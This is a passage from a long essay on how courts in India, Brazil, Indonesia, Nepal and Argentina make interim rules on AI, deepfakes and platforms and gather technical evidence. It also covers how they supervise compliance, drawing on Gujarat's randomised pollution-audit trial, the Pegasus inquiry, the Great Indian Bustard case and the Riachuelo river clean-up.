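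The figure measures how many decisions the courts made, not whether they reduced the number of deepfakes. Decisions would rise if judges became stricter, if rivals learned to complain about fakes or if campaigns made more of them using AI tools, which had become much better and cheaper since 2024. A decision can also reject the complaint. To judge the rules, researchers would need to know how many fakes circulated, how many people watched each one before it was removed and how many reappeared.

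In one case from the presidential race, a coalition of parties complained that Facebook's Brazilian company was restricting the reach of its posts. It also complained about unlabelled synthetic content and Facebook's AI tool. The full tribunal approved 17 urgent orders, backed by a daily fine, that would last until the end of the second round. After the election the judge in charge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, concluded that the company had complied only partly and late, and voted to uphold part of the claim (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026)). He also rejected the idea that the end of voting had made the case pointless. Otherwise, a platform could escape the consequences by waiting for election day to pass.

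Late compliance does more harm in an election than in most cases, because treating candidates equally is no use once people have voted. Worldcoin's deletion of iris scans, by contrast, was still useful eight months after the deadline.

Companies can also avoid a rule by leaving the market it covers. The 2024 rules require any platform that sells political advertising to keep a public archive showing who paid for each advertisement and whom it reached. They define political content broadly, including bills and the exercise of political rights. Instead of keeping an archive, Google stopped accepting political advertisements in Brazil that May. The public got no archive from Google, and candidates lost one way to reach voters, though they could still advertise on other platforms.

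The ban on recommending candidates is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can ask an AI system for a recommendation. For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Rio de Janeiro institute ITS Rio asked AI systems "who should I vote for?" in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May. A comparison like this is far better evidence of the rule's effect than a count of rulings, though a company may also change its product between the two dates for unrelated reasons.

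### One phrase in Indonesia's election law

Indonesia's Constitutional Court made a much narrower rule. The country's election law defines campaigning partly as presenting a candidate's "self-image", and a lawyer, Gugum Ridho Putra, challenged that phrase. On 2 January 2025 the court held that it is constitutional only if it means original, recent pictures without excessive AI manipulation. The judges reasoned that voters need accurate information about candidates.

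The court had already considered a complaint about a campaign photograph in 2019, when a losing candidate for Indonesia's upper house claimed that a rival, Evi Apita Maya, had won by making herself look too attractive in hers. The court rejected the claim. Prabowo Subianto, an ex-general whom activists accuse of human rights abuses, won the 2024 presidential election after appearing on campaign posters as a chubby AI-generated cartoon.

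Reading extra words into a statute is a common technique of constitutional courts, and it intrudes less on the legislature than a full code like *Vishaka*. But the judges could add only a phrase. They did not define "excessively", set a penalty or say who would examine the pictures, so the election commission has to decide these things. It is also unclear whether the ruling covers Prabowo's cartoon, which misled nobody about his face but may have softened his reputation. The ruling has not had a real test, because Indonesia's next national election is not due until 2029.

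### India's draft rules for its own courts

Judges have the strongest claim to make rules when they are regulating courts. India's Supreme Court published its draft rules on AI in the judiciary on 3 June 2026. The draft would forbid judges to decide a case on AI output alone, and would ban scoring people for their risk of reoffending or fleeing. Before adopting a system, a court would have to assess its training data, its security, and the risk of bias and error. Each court would also have to keep a register of its AI systems, listing each one's purpose, vendor, audits and failures. Shrivastava reports that Goswami sought a similar register from ministries.

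The draft is less cautious than this suggests. It presumes in favour of adopting AI "unless proved otherwise", and a court that restricts or refuses a tool must record its reasons. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, object that this reverses the usual burden for a risky technology, since the court has published no study of costs and benefits. They also object that the draft does not say what happens to someone who breaks the rules. Supporters could reply that delays from the enormous backlog in Indian courts also harm people, and that the draft keeps machines out of the decision. That is a good argument for translation and transcription tools, but it does not explain why a judge who doubts a tool should have to justify those doubts in writing when the vendor has proved nothing.

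The public had 17 days to comment. *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (LiveLaw, 18 July 2026) reports that the association of advocates entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court also urged caution. The regulations do not appear to be final, since the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran still described them as a draft on 24 November, in an article on how AI is changing Indian courts. Once they are final, each High Court's chief justice will choose when they take effect there, so they may apply in some states long before others.

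### The Gujarat petition and the Sahyog portal

A petition to restrain AI can end up giving the government more control over what people publish. In *Vikas Vijay Nair Versus State Of Gujarat* (2026), the petitioner asked the Gujarat High Court to make the authorities write a comprehensive framework against deepfakes, arguing that existing law was inadequate. The state and central governments replied that the law was adequate and that the platforms were ignoring it. The judges largely agreed, writing on 10 April 2026 that the matter was essentially about strictly enforcing existing rules.

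The judges then directed five platforms to join Sahyog, a central government portal through which officials tell companies to remove content. DeshGujarat's *Gujarat HC Issues Notices to Meta, Google, X, Reddit* (2026) names the five as Meta, Google, X, Reddit and Scribd. The judges did this in the same order in which they first asked the platforms to respond, so they had heard only from the petitioner and the two governments.

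Indian law has two routes for taking content down, and Sahyog uses the one with much weaker safeguards. Under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, officials may block content only on listed grounds such as national security or public order. A committee drawn from several ministries examines the request, the author or platform gets a hearing where feasible, and a senior civil servant approves the order with written reasons. Sahyog carries notices under section 79, which requires none of these steps. A platform loses its immunity for what its users post if it fails to act promptly on an official notice that the material is being used for something unlawful. In theory the platform can refuse and defend itself in court, but few companies will risk liability to protect a user's post, especially since rules issued in February 2026 give them three hours to comply.

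The judges had heard that X was the worst offender. In an affidavit, the home ministry told them that X had formally answered only 13 of 94 notices since 2024, a rate it called alarming, though the affidavit also contains a less alarming figure.

| Year | Links in notices to X | Links X disabled | Share disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,029 | 788 | 77% |
| 2025 | 121 | 70 | 58% |
| 2026 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
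| Total | 1,160 | 864 | 74% |

X had disabled about three-quarters of the links, so the 13 replies mostly show how often it wrote back. The ministry still had a point, because police cannot tell what a silent company has done, and a dangerous post may stay up while they wait. But the figures do not show how quickly X acted, how many of the links were deepfakes, or how many of the posts it left up were unlawful. The last of these matters most, because the law allows a platform to refuse a bad notice. The people who wrote the posts were not in court to address that question.

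Gujarat's government asked for still more power, proposing that platforms block content immediately when enforcement agencies told them to, with a review within a month. Under section 69A, when officials block something urgently without a hearing, the committee must review the decision within 48 hours. The judges did not grant the request.

In August X asked the Gujarat High Court to change the direction. X had already challenged Sahyog in Karnataka, where it lost in 2025 and appealed, and the Supreme Court had recently stayed that appeal along with related cases in Bombay, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In September the Supreme Court also stayed the Gujarat case while it considered the central government's request that it take over the case. The three judges named in Business Standard's *SC stays Gujarat HC proceedings on PIL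 seeking regulation of deepfakes* (2026) had turned Goswami away a month before. It is not clear that they also suspended the direction to join the portal. If they did not, X is under an order that it can no longer ask the High Court to change.

### Registration and the ban in Nepal

Nepal shows how a government that already wants to act can use a court's instruction. In August 2025 the Supreme Court, ruling on petitions about unlicensed online broadcasting and advertising, directed the government to make domestic and foreign platforms register before operating and to monitor unwanted content. Parliament had not passed a social media statute, but a bill was pending. Critics said the bill's vague offences would let officials jail people for what they posted.

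| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August | Supreme Court | Directs that platforms register and that the authorities monitor content |
| 25 August | Cabinet | Decides to enforce registration, citing the court |
| 28 August | Communications ministry | Gives platforms seven days |
| 4 September | Government | Orders 26 platforms blocked, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X |
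| 8 September | Police | Fire on protesters; at least 19 people die |
| 8 September, that night | Government | Lifts the ban |
| 9 September | Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli | Resigns as crowds burn public buildings, including the Supreme Court |

According to press reports, the judges required registration but did not order anyone to block a platform, let alone within a week. The government based those steps on directives it had issued in 2023, which required platforms to register and allowed the ministry to block those that did not. Most large companies had ignored the directives. The court's order gave ministers a reason to enforce them and allowed ministers to attribute the decision to the court.

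The judges contributed to the ban, but it would be wrong to blame them for the deaths, which eventually exceeded 70. Police officers chose to shoot, and the protesters were as angry about corruption and the wealth of politicians' children as about the ban. The judges ordered registration in a country that had blocked TikTok for nine months until August 2024, so they had reason to expect that officials would block companies that refused. They could easily have added that no one may block a platform until Parliament has passed a law with a right of appeal. The government could not then have presented the ban as obedience to the court.

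### The case for and against judge-made rules

Defenders of interim rules argue that people are also harmed when courts do nothing. Women in India had no protection against harassment in 1997, and Parliament had shown no hurry to provide it. An interim rule applies immediately and leaves the legislature free to replace it, as India's did. It can also serve as a trial run. When the 2013 statute kept the *Vishaka* committees, lawyers and employers already had 16 years of experience with them.

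The opposing argument is that voters can neither elect nor remove the judges. A parliament hears from many interests before it makes a rule for everyone, while judges hear from whoever is in the case. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R argue that courts should therefore use democratic procedures when they make law. The draft they criticize did at least go out for comment. *Vishaka* had no public consultation, and the employers who had to carry out the ruling were mostly absent.

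Brazil's tribunal shows that a court can consult properly. Before the 2026 revision, it held a public hearing and another in Belém for Indigenous peoples, and it received 326 suggestions on the campaign rules. For the 2024 rules, it published a table of proposals with the drafting judge's response to each (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024)). Artigo 19 (2026), a free expression group, still listed points in the revision that needed clarifying. Unlike an ordinary court in the middle of a lawsuit, the tribunal has a permanent staff and an election calendar that determines when consultation starts. An ordinary court could still publish a draft, invite comments for two months and let outsiders argue against it.

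Bad judge-made rules can also be hard to remove, because no one is responsible for reviewing them. In *Rajesh Sharma v State of Uttar Pradesh* (2017), India's Supreme Court worried that wives were making false complaints of cruelty, and told districts to set up volunteer committees to screen complaints before the police arrested anyone. Women's groups protested that this obstructed victims. No one had consulted the women affected, and the rule applied for 14 months, until another bench scrapped the committees in September 2018, holding that the court had gone beyond its role.

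Interim rules may also make legislators feel less urgency. India's government introduced its harassment bill in 2010, 13 years after the judges had asked for one. Politicians might have acted sooner without *Vishaka* to point to, or they might have waited even longer, and one country's history can't show which. An expiry date would reduce the risk, because the judges would have to review the rule and ask the government what it had done in the meantime.

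The content of a rule matters as much as its origin. *Vishaka* put duties on employers, including the state, and gave rights to people with little power. The guidelines that Goswami wanted would similarly have restrained ministries. The orders in Gujarat and Nepal instead gave officials more control over what the public may publish, and both governments welcomed it. Judges who expect resistance may find such orders the easiest to make, which is a reason to examine them more strictly. A court that orders a platform to cooperate with the police could at least require the listed grounds, written reasons and hearing that section 69A already provides for the person whose content would be blocked.

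## How judges find technical facts

Before ordering a deployer to change a system, a judge usually has to settle technical questions, such as how often the software makes mistakes and whether a proposed remedy would work. Judges have no inspectors of their own, so they have to rely on the evidence the parties bring or send someone else to find out. Indian courts have tried most ways of doing this, mainly in environmental cases, and economists have tested one in a randomised trial.

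### Where a judge can look

In an ordinary lawsuit, each side presents its own documents and experts and challenges the other's. This works best when both sides are about equally well informed. In a dispute over welfare software, the state holds the records and employs the people who understand them, while a family that has lost its rations can rarely afford an expert. Experts also have a reason to favour whoever pays them.

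A judge can reduce this imbalance by shifting the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v Union of India* (1996), a case about tanneries in Tamil Nadu, India's Supreme Court required the industrialist to prove that an activity was environmentally harmless. Colombia's transparency statute worked similarly in the CoronApp case. But shifting the burden only lets a judge decide without knowing the facts. If Telangana had to prove that its ration card software was accurate, and the state produced no figures, the family that sued would win, but nobody would know how many other families the software's errors had harmed. If the state did produce a study, someone would have to judge its quality, as with Worldcoin's impact assessment.

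A judge who wants independent evidence can appoint a commissioner to visit a place and report back. In *Bandhua Mukti Morcha v Union of India* (1984), the Supreme Court sent two lawyers to stone quarries near Delhi to interview workers believed to be in debt bondage. The state objected that nobody had cross-examined the lawyers or the workers. The judges accepted the reports as initial evidence, which the state could try to rebut. The court still uses such investigations. According to Chacko (2026) in *Daily Court Digest*, it ordered an independent survey of a hotel project near Nainital in July 2026. A lawyer who visited Bismillah Bee could have found out that she had no car, but that visit would not have shown how often the software made the same mistake.

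An expert committee has the technical knowledge that a commissioner usually lacks, but it can be slow. The Supreme Court asked one to define the Aravalli hills, a range in north-west India, and to recommend how to conserve them. Its deadline was 31 August, according to Hindustan Times' *SC refuses deadline extension for Aravalli panel submissions* (2026). Business Standard's *SC sets November 30 deadline for expert panel report on Aravalli Hills* (2026) reports that in September the committee was asking for time until February, and the judges gave it until 30 November. Politicians may also influence which experts are appointed. In July the court agreed to examine claims, also reported by Chacko, that political influence had shaped appointments to Karnataka's environmental assessment bodies.

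Compulsory third-party audits suit a problem that recurs at hundreds of sites, too many for a committee to visit. Their weakness is that the inspected firm usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### Gujarat's audit scheme

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has had such audits since the 1990s because of a lawsuit. Farmers in Kheda district petitioned the High Court over factory waste in the Khari river and a nearby canal, according to UPL University's *Environment Audit*. Most accounts, including the university's, date the resulting scheme to 1996. But Down To Earth's *Strange but true* (1997) reports that the judges drew it up on 6 January 1997, when they also told polluting factories on four industrial estates to shut down, and a later court order dates the scheme to 13 March 1997. The judges probably ordered the audits in 1996 and settled the terms over the next few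 months.

The scheme covered plants with a high potential to pollute. Makers of the most dangerous products had to deposit 100,000 rupees with the court to pay NEERI, a central government research institute, for an external audit. Plants in a second group, which polluted somewhat less, hired and paid private auditors themselves.

Even NEERI did not always inspect the plants. A pigment maker asked for its deposit back because NEERI's scientists had never visited. In *Gooly Chem vs State Of Gujarat* (Shah, 2003), the court refused, reasoning that NEERI could evaluate a plant from the pollution board's samples and needed to visit only if it had doubts. This kept the cost of audits down, but it made their quality depend on the board's samples.

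The private auditors had to visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The judges foresaw the conflict of interest, so they limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report, and a plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

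Plants could still shop for a cheap and lenient auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings. Manufacturers went to court to have the scheme scrapped, complaining that the board did not act on the reports, and lost in 2010.

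### A trial in 473 factories

In 2009 and 2010, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution board to test a different arrangement. Their trial covered 473 small and medium plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, all of which hired private auditors. Most were textile factories. The economists randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

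| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20 percent again without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks |

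The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also made surprise visits to some plants still audited under the old rules, which let the economists measure how honest those audits were.

The existing audits were dishonest. For particulate matter, the tiny solids in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants in a band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent in the colleges' readings. An auditor inventing a number would choose one in that band, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and may have run their filters harder that day, but that is very unlikely to have put so many readings just below the limit.

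Suppose that 59 of 100 such plants exceed the limit, but audits report only 7. Even if all 7 reports are correct, 52 violations, or 88 percent, go unreported, and each plant wrongly reported as over the limit would add one more. At least 52 of the 93 clean audits are therefore false. Without an audit, a judge would have put the chance that a plant was over the limit at 59 percent. A clean audit should have lowered that to 56 percent at best, so it provided almost no evidence that the plant complied.

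The new rules made auditors much more truthful. Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut that share by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just below the particulate limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

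Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Duflo and colleagues give the drop as 28 percent in a summary. Most of it was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the economists capped the top one percent of readings, the effect shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

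The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because most of the cleaning up was done by the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, and many of them stayed over the limit. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over, it did so in under 10 percent of cases. The audits worked because a regulator was ready to punish the worst offenders.

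The economists changed several things at once, so they could not tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the money helped. They tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

The board adopted random assignment and re-checks on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial. It is less clear how well the reform has lasted. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on Gujarat's air, the CAG complained that the audit reports were not public and that some readings did not match the board's own inspections. It concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated", but did not say how many readings were wrong or in which direction. Its sample also included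 refineries and power stations, which the trial did not.

Honest audits achieve little if the regulator lacks the staff to read them. The state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, although the number of permits the board had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020.

### What an AI audit would need

Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on AI audits, so the Gujarat results apply to them only by analogy. But the incentive is the same, because a firm that audits software also wants the deployer's next contract. A judge can weaken that motive by choosing the auditor, fixing the fee in advance and making the deployer pay it into court, as Gujarat's judges did with NEERI's fees. The motive is harder to weaken in a country with only two or three qualified firms, where the auditor may expect to work for the deployer later.

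Re-checking is harder with software than with a chimney. To re-check an audit of ration card software, a second auditor would need:

- the same version of the program with the same settings, including the cut-off for a match;
- a copy of the databases from the time of the original decisions, because officials keep adding and correcting records;
- a log of individual decisions, from which the second auditor rather than the deployer draws the sample;
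- the first auditor's finding on each family, and the definition of error behind it;
- a way to establish the truth without the software, such as visiting the family to see whether it owns a car.

The visits would probably cost the most, but without them the second auditor could confirm only that the program gives the same answer twice. The second auditor would not need to make many. Suppose the first auditor examines 1,000 cancelled cards and reports 20 wrongful cancellations when there were really 100. A second auditor who visited a random 200 of those families would find about 20 wrongful cancellations, while the first would have reported about four among the same families. That gap is too large to be chance. If there were really 25 wrongful cancellations in total, the second auditor would find about five, and the difference would prove nothing. Re-checks can therefore expose an auditor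 who hides most of the errors, but not one who understates them slightly.

A court that pays auditors for accuracy should also take care in measuring it. Gujarat's formula averaged the differences across pollutants, so an auditor who understated one and overstated another could still score well. The court would therefore need to compare an AI auditor's results group by group. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time, so the second auditor would have to ask each question repeatedly and compare how often the answers were wrong.

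### The Pegasus committee

All of this depends on access, which a powerful defendant can refuse. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported that Indian journalists, activists and opposition politicians might have been targeted with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Pegasus can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Several of those affected petitioned India's Supreme Court. The government cited national security, would not say whether it had bought the spyware, and offered to appoint a committee itself.

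On 27 October 2021 the judges rejected the offer because the government would have been investigating itself. They instead appointed a technical committee of three computing specialists. R. V. Raveendran, a retired Supreme Court judge, supervised the committee with help from a former police officer and an expert on technical standards, whom Bar and Bench names as Alok Joshi and Sundeep Oberoi. The committee had to find out whether anyone had used Pegasus on Indians' phones, who the victims were, whether any Indian government had acquired it, and what law authorised its use. It also had to recommend changes to surveillance law and cybersecurity. Surya Kant, one of the judges who appointed the committee, later turned away Goswami's petition partly because it was too technical.

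The committee examined 29 phones and found malware in five. According to The Wire's report from the hearing on 25 August 2022, it could not establish that the malware was Pegasus. The findings leave the allegation unresolved, because NSO designed Pegasus to leave few traces and the committee saw only phones whose owners had handed them over.

Purchase records could have shown, without any forensic work, whether the government had bought Pegasus. But the government did not cooperate. "The same stand you took here, you have taken there," Chief Justice N. V. Ramana remarked at the hearing. The judges could have ordered named officials to produce the records. Indian evidence law also allows judges to draw an adverse inference, which means treating a party's refusal to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would hurt its case. The judges do not appear to have done either. An adverse inference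 would be especially useful against an AI deployer that keeps auditors out, because the judge could accept the claimant's estimate of the error rate unless the deployer produced a better one.

The court received the report in a sealed cover and, according to The Leaflet, in three parts. The court had reasons for some secrecy, since the phones held private information and details of the malware could help attackers. The judges said they would put Raveendran's own report on the court's website (Madhyamam, *Supreme Court panel finds no conclusive proof of Pegasus spyware*) and would consider publishing a redacted version of the rest (Mishra, *Malware found in 5 phones, not established if it's Pegasus spyware*). Neither seems to have appeared. In April 2025 the court said it would not release anything touching on national security, though it might tell individuals whether the committee had found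 spyware on their phones.

Outsiders therefore know the findings only from what the judges said in court, and newspapers reported those remarks differently. The Tribune wrote that the committee had concluded Pegasus was not on the phones, which goes further than saying that the committee could not identify the malware. Other specialists also cannot check how the committee tested the phones, whereas Amnesty published the method it used to find traces of Pegasus on Indian phones in 2021.

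### The Great Indian Bustard

The Great Indian Bustard is a desert bird over three feet tall that can weigh 40 pounds. Most of the survivors live in Rajasthan, which estimated in 2013 that it had about 125 of the birds. The bustard's eyes are on the sides of its head, which helps it spot predators but not power lines ahead. M. K. Ranjitsinh and other conservationists petitioned the Supreme Court in 2019 to protect it.

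On 19 April 2021 the court restricted overhead lines across about 99,000 square kilometres of Rajasthan and Gujarat. Power companies had to bury all existing and future low-voltage lines in the birds' habitat. The judges knew that burying high-voltage lines was harder, so they appointed a three-member committee to assess feasibility case by case. Companies had a year to bury the existing lines where feasible.

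That November, three ministries asked the judges to change the order. The renewable energy ministry complained that the court had not heard it, although the area held a large share of India's solar and wind potential. The government argued that buried cables cost four to five times as much as overhead lines and lost about five times as much power. High-voltage cable came in 250-metre lengths, so a long line would need many joints, which would make it less safe. Sand would also cover the markers that warn farmers where not to dig.

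In *M K Ranjitsinh & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors* (Chandrachud, 2024), the court withdrew the general restriction on 21 March 2024. The Chief Justice wrote that unless judges consulted specialists first, they might give directions "without a full understanding of the issue". He added that they should be cautious about sweeping orders when the evidence was uncertain. This caution in effect put the burden of proof back on the conservationists, contrary to the approach in *Vellore*. The judgment also recognised a right to be free from the adverse effects of climate change, which gave solar power a constitutional argument of its own. *The Great Indian Bustard and climate rights* (Mishra and Siddiqui, 2026) says that India had not expressly recognised such a right before.

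The court asked both sides for names and then chose a new committee. Its seven members included wildlife specialists, the deputy director of a conservation foundation and officials from two ministries. Two power officials attended as invitees. The committee visited the desert, met power companies and villagers, and reported on Rajasthan in September 2024, a month late. Its members could not agree about Gujarat, and the judges had to order them to report on it anyway.

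The Supreme Court of India's final ruling of 19 December, *M.K. Ranjitsinh & Others Versus Union of India & Others* (2025), largely followed the majority's advice.

| | April 2021 | March 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | About 99,000 sq km | No general restriction while the committee worked | 14,753 sq km |
| New lines | Low-voltage lines underground | Overhead lines allowed, subject to any conditions the committee set | No overhead lines above 11 kilovolts, except in set corridors |
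| Existing lines | Bury low-voltage lines, and high-voltage lines where feasible | Left to the committee | In Rajasthan, bury 80 km of 33-kilovolt lines immediately and 250 km of critical lines within two years; reroute some others |

The judges went too far in 2021, since the protected area is now about 15 percent of what it was. But the government had also exaggerated when it told the court that burying lines was "practically impossible" at both high and low voltage. The committee then recommended immediately burying the 33-kilovolt lines, along with nearly 65 kilometres of 66-kilovolt lines in Gujarat where engineers found it feasible. Chandrachud had adopted many of the government's technical objections in his own reasoning, but he left the details to a committee, which could still choose a compromise that neither side had proposed.

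Even with expert advice, the judges still had to make some technical choices. One member of the committee dissented, arguing that another 657 square kilometres around Rasla should be protected because they linked two groups of birds. The majority replied that the area mattered for renewable energy and already had a dense network of lines. The judges sided with the majority, mostly repeating its reasons, and had no obvious way to test whether it was right.

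The judges handled bird diverters, devices that make power lines easier for birds to see, more carefully. The majority thought nobody had proved that diverters worked for bustards, while the Wildlife Institute of India, a government research body, recommended good-quality ones. The judges ordered at least one other agency to assess the diverters alongside the institute and to run a pilot project. As with the re-checks in Gujarat, the court would not have to rely on one body's measurements.

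The court took almost three years to withdraw the 2021 restrictions and another 21 months to replace them. The first committee had meanwhile let some projects go ahead with overhead lines, which limited the harm from the mistake. The court reconsidered because three ministries had the lawyers and engineers to show what was wrong with the order. Families harmed by a mistaken ruling on welfare software would probably have neither, and the judges might never learn of their error.

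## How courts supervise compliance for years

A court that issues a continuing mandamus can find out whether officials obeyed its order, and can correct the order if it was a mistake. Its supervision usually follows a cycle:

1. The judge tells the defendant to write a plan, or adopts one from an expert committee.
2. The judge sets a deadline for each task and names someone responsible for it.
3. The defendant files progress reports at fixed intervals.
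4. The judge holds a hearing, where the claimants and any outside monitor can dispute the reports.
5. The judge issues a new order to deal with whatever has gone wrong, perhaps by extending a deadline or making an instruction more exact.
6. If the defendant has no good excuse, the judge imposes a sanction, such as a daily fine.

The cycle then repeats and can continue for decades. The progress report is often the weakest part, because the defendant writes it and can fill it with meetings and plans.

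### The Riachuelo judgment

Argentina's Supreme Court supervised the clean-up of the Matanza-Riachuelo, a badly polluted river in Buenos Aires, for 16 years. The case began in 2004, when 17 people sued the national government, Buenos Aires province, the city of Buenos Aires and 44 companies. Some of the claimants lived in Villa Inflamable, a settlement in the petrochemical district of Dock Sud, and others worked at a hospital nearby. About 5.8 million people live in the river's basin, and 39 agencies in 17 jurisdictions shared responsibility for the river, according to *Activismo ambiental de los jueces y política del agua* (Ferro, 2020).

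In June 2006 the judges told the three governments to produce a joint plan. Congress created a basin authority, ACUMAR, that November, and several legislators said in the debate that they were acting because of the court. The judges had the University of Buenos Aires assess whether the plan was feasible. They gave their main judgment on 8 July 2008, in Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación's *Mendoza, Beatriz Silvia y otros c/ Estado Nacional y otros* (2008). It required ACUMAR, among other things, to:

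- inspect every company in the basin within 30 working days;
- order polluters without an approved treatment plan to stop discharging, within 180 days;
- adopt an international system for measuring progress within 90 working days;
- close all the illegal dumps it had identified within a year;
- map the population at risk within 90 days, and start health programmes 60 days after that.

Some of these deadlines were unrealistic. The basin has about 11,000 industrial firms by a later count, so ACUMAR would have had to inspect more than 360 every working day to meet its deadline. Even two years later, it had only about 50 employees. The judges set no completion date for sewers, drinking water and drains, and asked only for published plans with dates and budgets. The governments set the housing target in 2010, when they agreed to provide homes for 17,771 families living in dangerous conditions.

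The judges divided the monitoring among several bodies. A federal judge in Quilmes, a city south of the capital, would supervise the day-to-day work. The national auditor would track spending through a special code on every budget line in the plan. The national ombudsman would lead a monitoring body of the citizen groups that had joined the case, including Greenpeace and the environmental foundation FARN. If ACUMAR missed a deadline, its president would pay a daily fine, which the Quilmes judge could set high enough to deter delay.

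### How the monitoring weakened

The ombudsman's post fell vacant in 2009, and Congress left it empty. In 2016 the Supreme Court urged legislators to fill it and, in the meantime, allowed the citizen groups to make decisions by majority vote. The groups still lacked the ombudsman's legal standing, and their number fell from eight to five.

The Quilmes judge appears to have fined an ACUMAR president, Homero Bibiloni, in 2010, but there is little sign that such fines became routine. The judge lost his post in 2012 over alleged corruption in clean-up contracts. The Supreme Court then split the supervision between two other federal courts, both of which specialised in criminal law. For *Las buenas intenciones*, Fainstein (2025) interviewed court officials, prosecutors and public defenders who worked on the case. One defender called the choice of criminal courts inexplicable, since their staff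 knew nothing about relocating families. One of the two courts had no permanent judge from 2019 onwards. Appeals to the Supreme Court could take years, and the matter in dispute stalled until they were decided.

The Supreme Court itself remained active for about a decade. It issued more than sixty resolutions in the case, according to El Cronista's *Rosatti frente a un fallo sobre el Riachuelo*. In one of them, Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación's *Mendoza, Beatriz Silvia y otros c/ Estado Nacional y otros* (2017), the judges demanded the exact date by which homes would be finished for families living on the riverbank in two settlements. The city had promised to clear the riverbank more than ten years earlier. But the judges held their last public hearing in 2018.

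Their pressure helped build up ACUMAR. After they demanded a progress report in 2010 and called another hearing in 2011, its staff grew from 50 to 356, and most of the new employees were professionals. ACUMAR could then inspect factories and dumps on a much larger scale.

The judges had less success getting a stable measure of progress. ACUMAR adopted a set of indicators in 2010, revised it in 2014, 2017, 2021 and 2023, and was revising it again in 2024. In 2018, ten years after ordering a measuring system, the judges still complained that they could not tell how far ACUMAR had complied. An agency can also weaken protections while under court supervision. Ferro notes that in March 2017 ACUMAR authorised discharges of nine substances that were already banned, including DDT, and took more than two years to amend the rule.

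### Homes, sewers and health

ACUMAR's own figures show very uneven results. Cena Trebucq (2025) obtained them through an information request and reports them in *Entre el ajuste fiscal y el avance extractivista*.

| Task | Position reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Clearing the riverside path | 89% |
| Drinking water coverage | 82.1% |
| Listed polluters that had fixed their main problems | 74.1% |
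| Sewer coverage | 56.8% |
| Homes in the 2010 agreement | 42.5% |

The water and sewer figures measure levels rather than improvements, so they do not show how much the judges' pressure added. The housing figure is more informative because it started at zero.

The governments had completed 12.2 percent of the homes by 2014 and 24 percent by 2019. In March 2022, a supervising judge put the figure at 32.7 percent (Poder Judicial de la Nación, *Mendoza, Beatriz Silvia y otros c/Estado Nacional*, 2022). By 2024 the governments had finished 7,247 homes, or about 520 a year since the agreement. At that rate the last family would wait another 20 years, and the target does not account for population growth.

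Construction sped up somewhat after 2019, by which time the Supreme Court had stopped holding hearings. One possible reason is that Jorge Rodríguez, the judge in Morón in charge of housing, had begun giving more specific orders. In August 2019 his court told the three governments to reserve a quarter of each new project in the basin for these families until all of them had homes. In June 2023 it gave ACUMAR 36 months to finish the relocations. Another possible reason is that projects begun earlier were reaching completion.

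The largest achievement is a new sewage system with 30 kilometres of tunnels, a treatment plant and an outfall that releases treated waste 12 kilometres offshore. It is the first expansion of the metropolitan area's main sewers in more than 70 years, and should improve service for about 4.5 million people and allow another 1.5 million to connect. Contractors finished the tunnels in 2022 and the outfall in 2023, and the government announced in 2025 that the whole system was complete. The achievement is not due to the judges alone, because a World Bank loan helped pay for the system.

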